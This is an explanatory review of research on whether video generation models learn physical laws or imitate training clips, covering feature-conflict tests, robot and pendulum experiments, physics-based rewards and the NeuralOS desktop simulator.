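If a model imitates the closest training clip, its output depends on which features make a clip close. Kang and colleagues tested which features matter by making pairs of them conflict. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames that showed a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square as soon as the opening frames ended, and a red square turned into a red ball. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests.

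The researchers did the same for every pair of features, each time training on two of the four combinations and testing on the other two.

| Conflict | Example of training clips | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Red balls, blue squares | Colour stayed, shape changed |
| Size and shape | Each shape in its own size range | Size stayed, shape changed |
| Speed and shape | Slow balls, fast squares | Speed stayed, shape changed |
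| Colour and speed | Slow red balls, fast blue balls | Colour stayed, speed changed a lot |
| Colour and size | Small red balls, large blue balls | Colour stayed; size always changed in tests with two extreme sizes, but only slightly with a continuous range |
| Size and speed | Each size in its own speed range | Both mostly stayed, with a slight preference for size at the extremes |

From these results, Kang and colleagues infer the order colour > size > speed > shape. They found the same order with a compression network from another video model. When all the balls were red, the shifts in size and speed disappeared, which confirms that the conflict with colour had caused them.

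The order may have more to do with how many pixels each change affects than with concepts such as colour and shape. Recolouring a ball changes nearly every pixel on it, whereas turning it into a square mainly changes the corners. To test this, the researchers replaced the square with a ring, which has to fill its hole to become a ball. Colour then no longer always took priority, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The order therefore depends on the shapes and ranges tested, and there is little reason to expect the same one in street footage.

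The training data also make the mistake more likely, because colour predicts shape perfectly when every ball is red and every square is blue. Similarly, the only small shapes in one of Okawa and colleagues' training sets were blue triangles. But no training clip shows an object changing shape, and a model that had learned that objects keep their shape would have kept the blue ball round.

### Pretrained models and other designs

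Training from scratch makes the results easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether a model pretrained on millions of internet videos would do better. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Stable Video Diffusion, for 300,000 steps on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. They attribute the poor result to the large difference between internet videos and their simple clips.

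This is weak evidence about pretrained models in general, because it concerns one model and one kind of motion, and such long fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may have overwritten useful knowledge. An experiment with pendulums tests pretrained models more directly. Benchmarks of commercial generators cover many more tasks, but those generators' training data is undisclosed.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a second evaluation in which video diffusion models imitated the nearest training example. It also reports that the internal activations of such models contain information about whether a motion is physically plausible, even when the clips they generate violate physical laws. A model that generates an incorrect clip may therefore still have learned something about the physics.

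The type of model may matter more than its size. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) adapts Kang and colleagues' test to a model designed to learn how a latent state changes over time. The gap between this model's errors inside and outside the training range was less than a twentieth of the gap for a video diffusion model with 26 times as many parameters. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, it correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left. If independent tests confirm this result, the clips contain enough information to learn the rule, and video diffusion models fail because of how they learn from the clips.

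### Robots, ropes and water

The opening frames fully determine the balls' paths. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate the rest of a video from its first frame and the full sequence of actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. They built eight simulated tasks and trained a separate model with about 200 million parameters for each, usually on just under 2,000 recordings. Again, only the compression network was pretrained.

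The researchers compare the generated frames with the correct ones pixel by pixel. They give more weight to pixels that change during the correct clip, so a static background counts for little. The table shows the resulting error multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Change outside the training range | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Cubes near the table's edges, or more cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 |
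| Stacking cubes | New directions for the stack | 10.93 | 13.40 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of 3.1 m instead of 2.0 to 2.8 m | 2.61 | 12.86 |
| Moving a cloth | New cloth sizes | 63.68 | 93.67 |
| Pushing sand | More sand | 6.22 | 15.54 |
| Pouring water | Much less or much more water | 11.81 | 14.21 |
| Arm with seven joints | Targets farther out | 13.45 | 53.80 |
| Arm with two joints | Targets in unfamiliar corners | 5.63 | 8.89 |

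The error quadrupled for the seven-joint arm and rose almost fivefold for the rope, although the test rope was only 11% longer than the longest one in training. The two-joint arm stayed almost exactly on its correct path. Xue and colleagues conclude that simple geometric motion transfers well, but the motion of complicated joints and flexible materials transfers less well.

The error for pushing cubes fell, so a value outside the training range does not always make a task harder. The clips inside and outside the range may also contain different amounts of motion, which can change the pixel error even if the model predicts equally well.

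Some failures look like the model reverting to familiar cases. When there was more sand than in training, the pile sometimes shrank, and when the amount of water was unfamiliar, some of the water sometimes disappeared. Xue and colleagues did not compare these clips with the nearest training examples, so their results are consistent with imitation but do not confirm it.

Larger models helped in these tasks. Increasing the size from about 200 million to 800 million parameters reduced the seven-joint arm's unweighted pixel error by 32% outside the training range and 19% inside it. For the cloth, the error fell by 16% outside the range and 7% inside. Kang and colleagues saw no such benefit, perhaps because their models had to infer a ball's speed from three frames, whereas the actions specify how the arm moves throughout the clip. Even so, the largest model's error for the arm was 3.8 times as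 high outside the range as inside.

### Rewards computed from Newton's laws

If a generator does not learn a physical law from clips, engineers can try to add it during training. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Open-Sora, a pretrained video generator, on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fall, fly through the air or slide along ramps. They then trained it further with rewards computed from its own output.

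All these motions have constant acceleration, which means that velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next. A separate network estimates the optical flow φ_t, the distance and direction that each pixel moves between frame t and the following frame. Constant acceleration then requires

`φ_(t+1) − 2φ_t + φ_(t−1) = 0`

and the training penalises any deviation from zero. The penalty alone has a trivial solution, because an object that stands still or vanishes also satisfies the equation. A model trained this way reduced its average motion by two-thirds. Le and colleagues prevented this with a second penalty, which compares the visual features of the generated clip with those of the correct simulation.

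Reward training reduced the velocity error from 0.423 to 0.382, or about 10%, on higher drops, steeper ramps and other conditions outside the training range. Inside the range, the error fell from 0.279 to 0.263. Most of the gap remained, with the error outside the range 52% higher than the error inside before the reward training and 45% higher after it. On 361 real videos of falling objects, the velocity error fell by only 2.4%.

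*PhysRVG* (2026), which also applies physics-based reinforcement learning to a video model, shows examples whose opening frames it calls out-of-distribution. These frames come from its evaluation set or from another video generator. They may look unfamiliar while the objects move at ordinary speeds, so they don't test extrapolation in Kang and colleagues' sense.

Le and colleagues' equation cannot by itself teach a model the right speed, because any motion with constant acceleration satisfies it. In the earlier example, the ball moves 0.2 units per frame in the first frames and 0.125 afterwards. The left side of the equation is −0.075 and then +0.075 around the change of speed. In every later frame it is zero, although the ball is still moving at the wrong speed.

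## Swinging lamps in an earthquake: a physical law learned from video alone

Le and colleagues added a law of motion to the training of a video generator and got only a modest improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, left physics out of the training objective. They fine-tuned six pretrained video backbones on simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Five of the six learned to swing the lamp much like a real pendulum, with wide swings taking slightly longer than narrow ones, a difference the training clips barely show. But most of these models needed two seconds of existing motion to get this right. Given only one picture of a lamp raised to one side, some left it hanging in mid-air. The paper is a recent preprint, and no other group has replicated it.

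### The lamp and its equation

Each 12-second clip runs at 24 frames per second and shows one lamp from the side against a black background. The view has no perspective, so every pixel covers 20.4 mm and a tracking program can measure the lamp's position in millimetres. The lamp starts at rest, and the ceiling moves only sideways. Li and colleagues took the ceiling's motion from simulated buildings shaken by recorded earthquakes and kept the strongest 12 seconds of each. The 5,206 training clips draw on 91 earthquake records, 15 buildings, eight lamp shapes and five lengths.

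The lamp and its rod form one rigid body, which moves according to

`θ̈ + 2ζω_n θ̇ + ω_n² sin θ = −(ü / L_d) cos θ`

The angle between the rod and the vertical is θ. One dot over a symbol means its rate of change, and two dots mean its acceleration. The ceiling's sideways displacement is u. The equivalent length L_d is the length of a simple pendulum (a small weight on a weightless string) with the same period as the lamp. It depends on how the lamp's mass is distributed. The natural frequency is ω_n = √(g/L_d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the damping ratio ζ = 0.005 sets how quickly a swing dies away.

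The left side of the equation describes the lamp's inertia, its friction and the pull of gravity, and the right side describes the push from the ceiling. A lamp with an equivalent length of 1 metre swings once every 2.0 seconds, and an undisturbed swing takes about a minute to shrink to a third of its size. The lamp's position therefore depends on all the shaking since the start of the clip, so the last two seconds of shaking are not enough to work out where the lamp is.

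### What the models receive

The model receives the ceiling's motion in two streams. The visual stream is a video of the moving ceiling and pivot with the lamp hidden, which shows where the push acts. The numeric stream gives the ceiling's displacement 120 times per second, the equivalent length and the length of the rod. In Wan, the most accurate of the six backbones, each latent frame covers four video frames, or a sixth of a second. For each latent frame, the numeric stream supplies 20 displacements, 20 changes in displacement and the two lengths, 42 numbers in all. A small network turns these numbers into a single vector and adds that same vector at every position in the frame, so they carry no information about where anything is in the picture.

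Li and colleagues froze the backbones' original weights and trained only small added components. The training loss is the usual squared error of flow matching, with errors on the lamp weighted more heavily. It has no term for gravity, the rod or the period. When the inputs determine how a clip continues, the best network under this loss reproduces that continuation. But the loss covers only the earthquakes in the training set, so many different networks could fit those clips equally well and still produce different continuations for a new earthquake.

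The models generate video in six two-second windows. The first window starts from a single frame, and each later one continues from the model's own output in the previous window.

Before fine-tuning, none of the backbones produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most could not even keep the object's shape. After fine-tuning, the researchers tested them on 400 unseen cases, each of which differed from the training data in one way. The change was a new earthquake record, a new building, a wider range of lengths (0.70 to 1.76 metres, compared with 0.81 to 1.51 in training), or one of five other objects in place of the lamp, such as a plant basket or a birdcage. Wan's average error in horizontal position was 18.7 mm, less than one pixel. Four other backbones (Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos and Kandinsky) had errors of 22.3 to 25.7 mm, and SANA's was 62.0 mm.

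### Changing the earthquake halfway through

A model could achieve a low error by replaying a training clip of a similar earthquake. To test for this, Li and colleagues took 24 unseen cases and halved, switched or stopped the ceiling's motion after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions, or branches. Each branch is identical to its original until then, so any later difference in the lamp's movement should come from the new ceiling motion.

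The equation of motion gives the correct path with and without the edit. The score compares the change in the generated path with the correct change:

`N = RMS(Δx̂ − Δx̃) / RMS(Δx̃)`

Here Δx̃ is the correct change in the lamp's position relative to the ceiling, Δx̂ is the generated change, and RMS (root mean square) measures typical size over time. A perfect response scores 0, and a lamp that moves with the ceiling scores 1. A model that ignored the edit would score above 0.74 on every branch. The researchers counted a model as following a branch if it scored below 0.5 and its generated change correlated positively with the correct one. Wan followed 60 of the 63 branches, SANA followed 27, and the other four models each followed between 53 and 63.

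A model could not pass this test by replaying training clips. A clip chosen to match the first six seconds would continue in the same way whether or not the shaking then stopped. The model also could not find a clip to match the altered shaking, because the edits are unlike any record in the training set. When the ceiling stops, the lamp has to keep swinging at its own period, starting from its position and speed at that moment.

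The test does less to rule out the possibility that the model joins short pieces of different training clips. Each window lasts only two seconds, and the training clips may well include two-second stretches in which the lamp swings while the ceiling is nearly still.

### Resonance and the arc

Because a rough imitation of a pendulum might also respond to edits, Li and colleagues divided the pendulum's motion into three tiers and designed a behavioural probe for each. If the lamp swings to a maximum angle of θ_0 radians, the effects in the three tiers grow with θ_0, θ_0² and θ_0³, so in small swings each is much weaker than the one before.

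The strongest effect is linear resonance. In small swings, the lamp amplifies shaking near its own frequency and hardly responds to faster shaking. If the ceiling moves back and forth steadily at frequency f, the ratio of the lamp's movement to the ceiling's is

`H(Ω) = 1 + (D / L_d) · Ω² / (1 − Ω² + 2iζΩ)`

where Ω is f divided by the lamp's natural frequency in swings per second, D is the distance from the pivot to the tracked point on the lamp, and i is the imaginary unit, which accounts for the delay between the two movements. If D equals L_d and we ignore the slight damping, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − Ω²). At a tenth of the natural frequency the ratio is 1.01, so the lamp travels with the ceiling. At twice the natural frequency it is −0.33, so the lamp moves a third as far as the ceiling and in the opposite direction. Near Ω = 1 the denominator approaches zero, and the swing builds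 up.

The probe estimates this ratio in four frequency bands. All six backbones reproduced the pattern, with errors of 0.1 to 6% at resonance.

The second tier concerns the lamp's height. The ceiling moves only sideways and no input specifies any vertical movement, but the lamp has to rise as it swings because the rod keeps it at a fixed distance from the pivot. At a sideways displacement of x̃ from the pivot, its height above the lowest point is

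`z = D − √(D² − x̃²) ≈ x̃² / 2D`

With D = 1 metre, a swing to 30° moves the lamp 500 mm sideways and 134 mm up. A swing to 10° raises it only 15 mm, which is less than a pixel. The lamp is highest at both ends of its swing, so it rises and falls twice in every full swing. All six backbones reproduced this timing correctly.

To check the height, the probe measures how far the lamp strays from its circle. A lamp on the circle scores 0, and one that moves sideways correctly but never rises scores 1. A backbone passes if it scores below 0.5, which is a lenient standard. Five passed, but SANA scored 0.64 for swings between 10° and 30°.

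### Wide swings take longer

The third tier is called nonlinear softening. Gravity pulls a pendulum back with a force proportional to sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ itself. The pull at wide angles is therefore weaker than a simple proportional rule would give, and the period increases:

`T(θ_0) = (2T_n / π) · K(sin(θ_0 / 2)) = T_n (1 + θ_0²/16 + …)`

T_n = 2π/ω_n is the period of very small swings, and K is a standard function, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind.

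For an equivalent length of 1 metre, T_n is 2.006 seconds. An angle of 10° is 0.1745 radians, so θ_0²/16 is 0.0019 and the period is 2.010 seconds. An angle of 60° is 1.047 radians. The same term is now 0.0685, which gives 2.144 seconds, and the full formula gives 2.153. Widening the swing from 10° to 60° therefore lengthens the period by

`2.153 / 2.010 − 1 = 0.071, or 7.1%`

The difference is 0.143 seconds per swing, or about three and a half video frames. After five swings, a lamp whose period did not depend on the angle would be a third of a cycle ahead of the real one.

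To test this, Li and colleagues released the lamp at angles between 10° and 60° under a motionless ceiling, so that no shaking could impose a period on it. They first gave each model two seconds of a correct swing that ended at the release angle. They then measured how much of the correct lengthening the model reproduced:

`η = (R_generated − 1) / (R_true − 1)`

R is the period at the wide angle divided by the period at 10°. η = 1 means the period lengthens by the right amount, and η = 0 means it does not change. Because R compares two periods from the same model, motion that is slightly too fast or slow at every angle does not affect the score.

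Five backbones passed at both 45° and 60° with every random seed, and their median values of η ranged from 0.60 to 1.32. At 60°, the ends of that range would correspond to lengthenings of 4.3% and 9.4%. These models reproduce the effect but only roughly match its size. SANA passed at 45° and failed at 60°.

Two seconds of history cover about one swing, so a model might have copied the period from it. To test this, the researchers replaced the history with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but had the same period at every angle. If the model had been copying, the softening would have disappeared, but η fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, and the difference faded within six seconds.

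### Why such a small effect matters

In the two-second training windows, the correction for softening is 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and the rise along the arc is 5.8%. Training minimises squared error, so a model that gave the lamp a constant period could still have a low average error, and its clips would look right. The difference shows when the lamp is released from a wide angle, because the softening is no longer negligible.

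Li and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that a model trained on pixels can learn a part of a law that contributes almost nothing to the training signal. It is weaker evidence of extrapolation, because the training clips include wide swings. About 1.0% of the training windows, or roughly 300 if every clip supplies six, include swings beyond 45°, and these windows account for most of the nonlinear correction.

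The backbones' pretraining videos may also have included pendulums, but the softening does not depend on them. The researchers trained two smaller models from scratch on the same clips, reusing only Wan's compression network. Both passed the softening test when given two seconds of history, and their errors on 120 validation cases were about half as large as Wan's.

### A single picture of a raised lamp

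The same release goes much worse when the model receives one frame instead of two seconds of history.

| Backbone | Average horizontal error | Resonance | Arc | Softening after two seconds of history | Softening from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | With three of four random seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
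| Cosmos | 24.9 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA | 62.0 mm | Yes | No | No | No |

Hunyuan and Helios left the lamp motionless in all 40 releases from 60°. In the other, milder failures, the swing shrank, or its period stayed constant or even shortened at wide angles. The swings of Kandinsky, Helios and SANA mostly grew over time, which is impossible for a lamp that nobody is pushing. However, all six backbones swung the lamp in at least 78 of 80 releases from 10° and 20°.

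Li and colleagues explain these results by separating three abilities. A model must learn the law that determines how the lamp moves from a given state, estimate that state from its input, and propagate it correctly from one window to the next. Hunyuan's lamp freezes because the model lacks a usable starting state. The equation of motion needs both an angle and a speed, and a single frame shows only the angle. Hunyuan swings the lamp correctly after two seconds of history, so the frozen lamp is not a sign that it failed to learn the law.

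Missing information about speed does not fully explain the frozen lamp, since a lamp could not stay at 60° whatever its starting speed. Another possible reason is that every training clip begins with a lamp at rest, which stays still until the ceiling moves. A model that imitates this beginning will also hold a raised lamp still. Hunyuan's problem may be broader, because after fine-tuning it also produced still clips in most of the general video benchmark cases where it had previously produced motion.

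Models also did better with extra frames in tests on recordings of real objects. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, gave generators the opening of about 130 filmed experiments and scored how well the continuation obeyed the equations of motion and conservation laws, with 1 as the best score. Models given several frames scored 0.59, compared with 0.50 for those given one. Some models often left the object still, and pendulums were among the hardest cases. The two groups differed in their models as well as their inputs, so this comparison is less controlled than the lamp releases.

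### Reading the period from the picture

A model also needs the lamp's natural period, which it could take from the picture or from the numbers it receives. The two always agree in the training clips, because each combination of shape and rod comes with the same numbers. To test which source the model uses, Li and colleagues supplied wrong numbers. They then calculated a fitted length for each generated clip, the equivalent length that makes the equation of motion best match the clip.

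When every test case came with the same false length of 1.134 metres, the fitted lengths still followed the true ones closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. The error of an ordinary simulation of the equation, which uses whatever length it receives, rose from 11.5 mm to between 175 and 214 mm, while Wan's error was 38 to 39 mm. The models had learned to estimate the period from the lamp's appearance and made little use of the length they were given.

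This works for length because length is visible in a still picture. Gravity is not, and it never varied in the training clips, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would correctly generate a lamp swinging on the Moon. Other generators do badly when a prompt specifies physical quantities like gravity. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten image-to-video models for scenes with particular values of gravity, friction or speed, then worked out which values the generated motion implied. The implied gravity had almost no relation to the requested one. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², the motion from the model with the lowest gravity error matched 11.8 m/s², which is more than the Earth's 9.8 m/s².

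Fine-tuning on simulated clips with varied values reduced these errors, even for kinds of interaction that the researchers had left out of training. Adding a dedicated encoder for the numbers reduced them further. So a model may need examples in which a number matters before it will use the number.

### Passing the motion on, and missing the impacts

Even a model with the right law and starting state can drift, because each window takes its state from generated frames. Li and colleagues removed 61 to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds by replacing the model's own history with the correct one at every step. With the model's own history, the error of each window grew almost in proportion to the number of windows so far. Independent errors would partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number.

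The inherited error lies mainly in the motion, not in the picture quality. Redrawing the generated history as clean frames with the same slightly wrong swing hardly changed the error. Freezing the correct history at its last frame, which keeps the lamp's position but removes its motion, made the errors about ten times as large.

The lamp's swing also dies away faster when a model takes shorter steps, keeping fewer of its 48 new frames before starting the next window. For Wan, it dies away up to twice as fast. Numerical simulations have a similar flaw, since their artificial damping can depend on the size of the time step.

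Brief events remain a problem even with the correct history. The researchers trained a version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a rocking block, which tips from edge to edge on a shaking floor. The block correctly rocked more slowly at larger amplitudes. But a block should also lose some angular speed each time it hits the floor, and in the generated clips it lost only 31% of the correct amount. Neither more denoising steps nor a correct history raised this to half.

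Real simulation clips keep the full loss after compression and restoration, so the compression network is not the cause. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the model has much less to learn from in an impact, which is over almost at once, than in softening, which affects every swing.

### Imitation and extrapolation in the same experiment

The lamp results at first seem to contradict the nearest-case imitation that Kang and colleagues observed. Every fitted length from Wan, Hunyuan and Helios was below the training range for the 0.70-metre objects and above it for the 1.76-metre objects. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away. A model that copied the closest training lamp would have given these objects that lamp's period.

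The two models trained from scratch behaved more like those of Kang and colleagues. Their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the first frame showed three objects, the two models merged them into a single object in the centre, as in every training clip. All six pretrained backbones kept the objects separate. In Wan, Helios and Hunyuan, each object also swung at its own period, though no training clip shows more than one object.

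Pretraining therefore seems to explain much of the difference. It does not guarantee success, since Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Stable Video Diffusion also failed at unfamiliar speeds. Li and colleagues used newer backbones and froze their original weights, which may have preserved what the backbones learned in pretraining, but no experiment has tested either factor separately. In *Force Prompting* (2025), Gillman, Herrmann and colleagues used simulated clips of only a few objects to teach a pretrained model to respond to pushes and wind. They similarly credit pretraining for how well the model generalised.

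A backbone's model of pendulum motion is probably incomplete before fine-tuning. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several generators without fine-tuning, giving each a picture of a real pendulum and a description of its motion. Wan 2.2 produced a smooth oscillation that fitted the expected form almost perfectly, but its period was 1.93 seconds instead of 1.06, which would require a pendulum more than three times as long. The model may therefore learn from pretraining that hanging objects swing, and learn the timing from the lamp clips.

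Extrapolation is also easier in this task than it was with the balls, because the input describes the driving motion throughout the clip, as it did with the robot arms, and the length is visible in every frame that shows the lamp. The pretrained models also fall back on familiar cases where the input gives less help. When the researchers moved the pivot 750 mm from the centre, four of the six placed it 75 to 288 mm too close to the centre. Hunyuan stopped making this error once it received the support video through one of its own input channels instead of an added one.

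These tests all measure behaviour. Li and colleagues say a network has learned a law if the motion it generates obeys that law in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the network. Only tests of internal activations could show whether the network represents an angle or a period.

The scene is also very narrow, and the correct answers came from the same equation that generated the training clips. In the closest thing to an outside check, Wan animated a photograph of a real lamp under six new earthquake records, without further training. The swings implied lengths of 1.44 to 1.63 metres, compared with 1.41 to 1.57 metres from the lamp's geometry. But the researchers again compared the motion with their equation, not with footage of that lamp in an earthquake.

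## NeuralOS: a desktop model that runs an application never installed

Unlike a swinging lamp, which moves a little in every frame, a computer desktop may hardly change for two seconds after a double-click and then show a browser window. To generate that window at a sensible time, a model has to retain information about the double-click through frames that show little or no trace of it.

NeuralOS, the desktop model by Rivard and colleagues, can open and close programs when the user clicks. It can run the shooter game Doom because of fabricated recordings in its training data. A less spectacular test gives better evidence of generalisation, because the model sometimes showed a folder correctly 256 frames after the user had created it, although training never covered more than 64 frames at a time.

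### Tracking the computer and drawing the screen

NeuralOS has two main networks. A tracker follows the state of the computer, such as which windows are open, and a renderer draws the screen. The tracker is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which stores its memory in a fixed number of values and updates them at every frame. It has 2.2 billion parameters, compared with 263 million for the renderer.

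The RNN has two layers. At each frame, the lower layer receives the cursor position, the mouse buttons and the keys, along with its own memory and the upper layer's last output. It then uses attention to look up relevant parts of the previous frame, for example to check whether a slow program has opened yet. The upper layer combines this information with its own memory.

The renderer is a diffusion model guided by a map of the cursor and the output of both RNN layers. It generates a latent of 64 × 48 cells, which corresponds to a screen of 512 × 384 pixels. The renderer has no direct access to earlier frames, so it gets information about them only through the RNN.

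Rivard and colleagues first tried a transformer that used the past frames as its memory. It needed more space with every new frame, from 21.6 gigabytes in the shortest test to over 40 in the longest, which was too much for the GPU. The RNN used 12 gigabytes throughout. But the RNN must compress the whole session into a memory of fixed size, and it loses anything it leaves out that is no longer on the screen.

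The cursor gets its own map because each latent cell covers 8 × 8 pixels, which is too coarse to place a pointer exactly. The map assigns a value to every cell (i, j):

`M(i, j) = exp(−((i − x/8)² + (j − y/8)²) / 2)`

Here x and y are the cursor's coordinates in pixels. If x = 100, then x/8 is 12.5, and columns 12 and 13 both get the value 0.88 in the cursor's row. If the cursor moves two pixels to the right, the values change to 0.75 and 0.97. The renderer can therefore determine the cursor's position within a cell by comparing neighbouring values, whereas a map that marked only one cell would lose this information.

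With the map, the generated cursor was off by an average of 1.6 pixels horizontally and 1.4 vertically. An earlier version without it was off by 130 and 96 pixels, not much better than random placement, though that version was also trained somewhat differently. A cursor in a place that appears in no recording is new only in its position, which the input supplies almost directly.

### Four stages of training

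When Rivard and colleagues trained the RNN and the renderer together from the start, the renderer relied on the noisy frame it had to clean up and ignored the RNN's output. The RNN therefore received almost no training signal, so they first trained it alone to predict the next latent frame, minimizing squared error.

The RNN's predictions were blurry because the average of all plausible outcomes minimizes squared error. If a window has a 30% chance of opening in the next frame, the prediction with the lowest expected error is roughly a window at 30% opacity. In the second stage, the researchers trained the RNN together with the renderer, which is a diffusion model. It can sample one outcome instead of averaging them, so the window either opens or stays closed.

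The third stage uses scheduled sampling to reduce exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on real frames but has to continue from its own. In one of every 20 training steps, the model's own version of the most recent frame replaces the real one in the input. The frame it has to predict still comes from the recording, so the model learns to continue correctly from slightly flawed input. Without this stage, the picture deteriorated within a short series of frames.

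Scheduled sampling only partly solves the problem, because it replaces a single frame with a generated one and leaves the earlier frames real. After a minute of use at the recordings' rate of 15 frames per second, a rollout depends on 900 generated frames.

The first three training stages used windows of 32 frames, or about two seconds. Firefox can take up to 30 frames to open, so these windows barely cover the time between a double-click and its result. The fourth stage extended them to 64 frames. Most windows begin in the middle of a session, when programs may already be open, so the RNN learns two starting memories, one for windows that begin at the start of a session and one for windows that begin partway through.

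Only about 2.8% of frames differ from the previous one by an average of more than a tenth of the pixel range, and most of the others show little more than a moving cursor. The researchers therefore began each of the first two training stages with only the frames that changed this much, then continued with all the recordings.

A comparison with DIAMOND, a diffusion model designed for video games, helps separate the effect of scheduled sampling from that of the RNN. Rivard and colleagues gave DIAMOND the same desktop recordings, a window of 64 frames and the same amount of computation as a briefly trained NeuralOS. DIAMOND's picture collapsed after the first sudden change, when a folder opened. With scheduled sampling and further training, it could recover from a damaged picture but still could not launch programs. Clean frames are apparently not enough if the model doesn't retain what the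 user has done. The experiment doesn't prove that the RNN made the difference, because the two models also differ in other ways.

### The close-button shortcut

The recordings come from Ubuntu Linux with the XFCE desktop, reduced to a few programs, mainly Firefox, a terminal, the Home folder and the Trash. Each lasts 30 seconds. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 2,000 of them, and a script that moves the mouse, clicks and types at random made 120,000.

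The agent explored the desktop by locating every element it could click, clicking one to reach a new screen state, and repeating the process there. This built a tree of states with the empty desktop at its root. From the ends of the branches, the agent continued freely for a fixed time. The method produced purposeful sequences that random clicking would rarely find.

When the researchers trained the model on these demonstrations alone, it wrongly learned to close a window as the cursor moved towards the close button, even if nobody clicked. A purposeful user rarely moves the cursor there except to close the window, so the movement predicts the closing almost as well as the click does.

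Random recordings break this link because the cursor also passes over the button without clicking. In a hypothetical dataset, 98 of 100 agent movements to the button end in a click, so a model that treats the movement as the cause is wrong only twice. Adding 900 random movements, of which only 50 end in a click, makes the same model wrong 852 times in 1,000. The correct rule now has a much lower training error than the shortcut.

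The random script separates a cue from a cause, as repainting a slow shape does in the toy arena, but it does so inside the training data, by varying the movement and the click independently. This works when the developers know which actions to separate. It also has limits in NeuralOS, whose published failures include frames in which the cursor moves to a browser tab's close button without clicking it.

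To make the script more realistic, the researchers gave the cursor curved paths and deliberately added double-clicks. Random clicking seldom produces double-clicks, and without enough of them the model would train on few examples of programs opening.

### How accurate the familiar desktop is

NeuralOS's failures on new content have to be compared with its performance on familiar content. Rivard and colleagues sorted the large changes in the recordings into 73 categories and took ten examples of each from recordings they had set aside. They gave NeuralOS the real frames and inputs up to each change, and the next frame it generated matched the correct category in 37.7% of the 730 cases. Always choosing the same category, which the paper calls majority voting, would score 1.4%, or one in 73.

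The low score partly reflects variable timing. A window that opens one frame later than in the recording counts as a mismatch, although a real computer could have been equally slow. Suppose a window is equally likely to open in any of three consecutive frames. A perfect simulator that has not yet opened it will do so with a probability of 1/3 in the first frame, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third. Since the real window is also equally likely to open in each of them, the simulator's expected score is

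`(1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 0.61`

With ten possible frames instead of three, the expected score falls to 0.29. NeuralOS's 37.7% is therefore far better than guessing, but it doesn't show how many of the mismatches are real mistakes.

Another test allowed for delays by waiting until a program should have finished opening or closing. The researchers generated 150 sequences with random cursor paths and click positions on the icons of the four main programs. They compared frames 40 steps after a double-click on Firefox, ten steps after a double-click on another program, and five steps after a click to close. The average error per pixel was 0.006 of the full range for opening Firefox and 0.001 in every other case, so the windows opened and closed correctly.

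Such a small average can hide wrong text. A letter that occupies 8 × 16 pixels covers 0.07% of the screen, so even a completely wrong one hardly changes the average. NeuralOS is unreliable at showing the characters that a user types into the terminal. The terminal appears throughout its training data, so the same fault in an unfamiliar program would not be evidence that unfamiliarity caused it.

People could hardly distinguish the generated desktop from a real one by watching. Participants saw a real and a generated clip of the same interaction and had to pick the real one. The researchers repeated the test with the bottom 40 pixels removed, because a counter of free disk space there flickers in generated clips.

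| Clip length | Correct choices, full screen | Correct choices, bottom removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| 40 seconds | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| 60 seconds | 59.3% | 50.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Each participant judged 30 pairs per condition, but the paper does not state how many people took part. Each percentage would fit about 60 answers (33 out of 60 is 55.0%). If so, chance alone could easily produce anything between 37% and 63%, so even 59.3% is not clear evidence that viewers noticed a difference.

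The participants also couldn't control the mouse. They could judge whether a window looked right but couldn't type a command or reopen a folder to see if its contents had changed. The result supports the claim that short clips look real, which is much weaker than the claim that the desktop behaves like a real one.

### Doom from fabricated recordings

To add Doom, Rivard and colleagues fabricated demonstrations in which a user clicks a Doom icon on the desktop and the game starts. They spliced gameplay from separate recordings into the desktop footage. After training, NeuralOS opened the game from its icon and returned to the desktop when the user closed it.

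The training data therefore includes Doom even though the recorded computers never had it, because the researchers added a Doom window to the Ubuntu desktop before training began. For the model, launching Doom is the same kind of task as launching Firefox. Both appear in the data as a change in pixels after certain clicks, and nothing marks Firefox as a real program and Doom as an edit.

The demonstration shows that developers can teach such a model a program by fabricating footage of it. NeuralOS has no pretrained video backbone that could have supplied knowledge of the game, so it is unusually clear that the model learned the game from the fabricated footage. Rivard and colleagues suggest that models might eventually learn interfaces from synthetic demonstrations alone. A designer could then show how a program should respond without writing its code.

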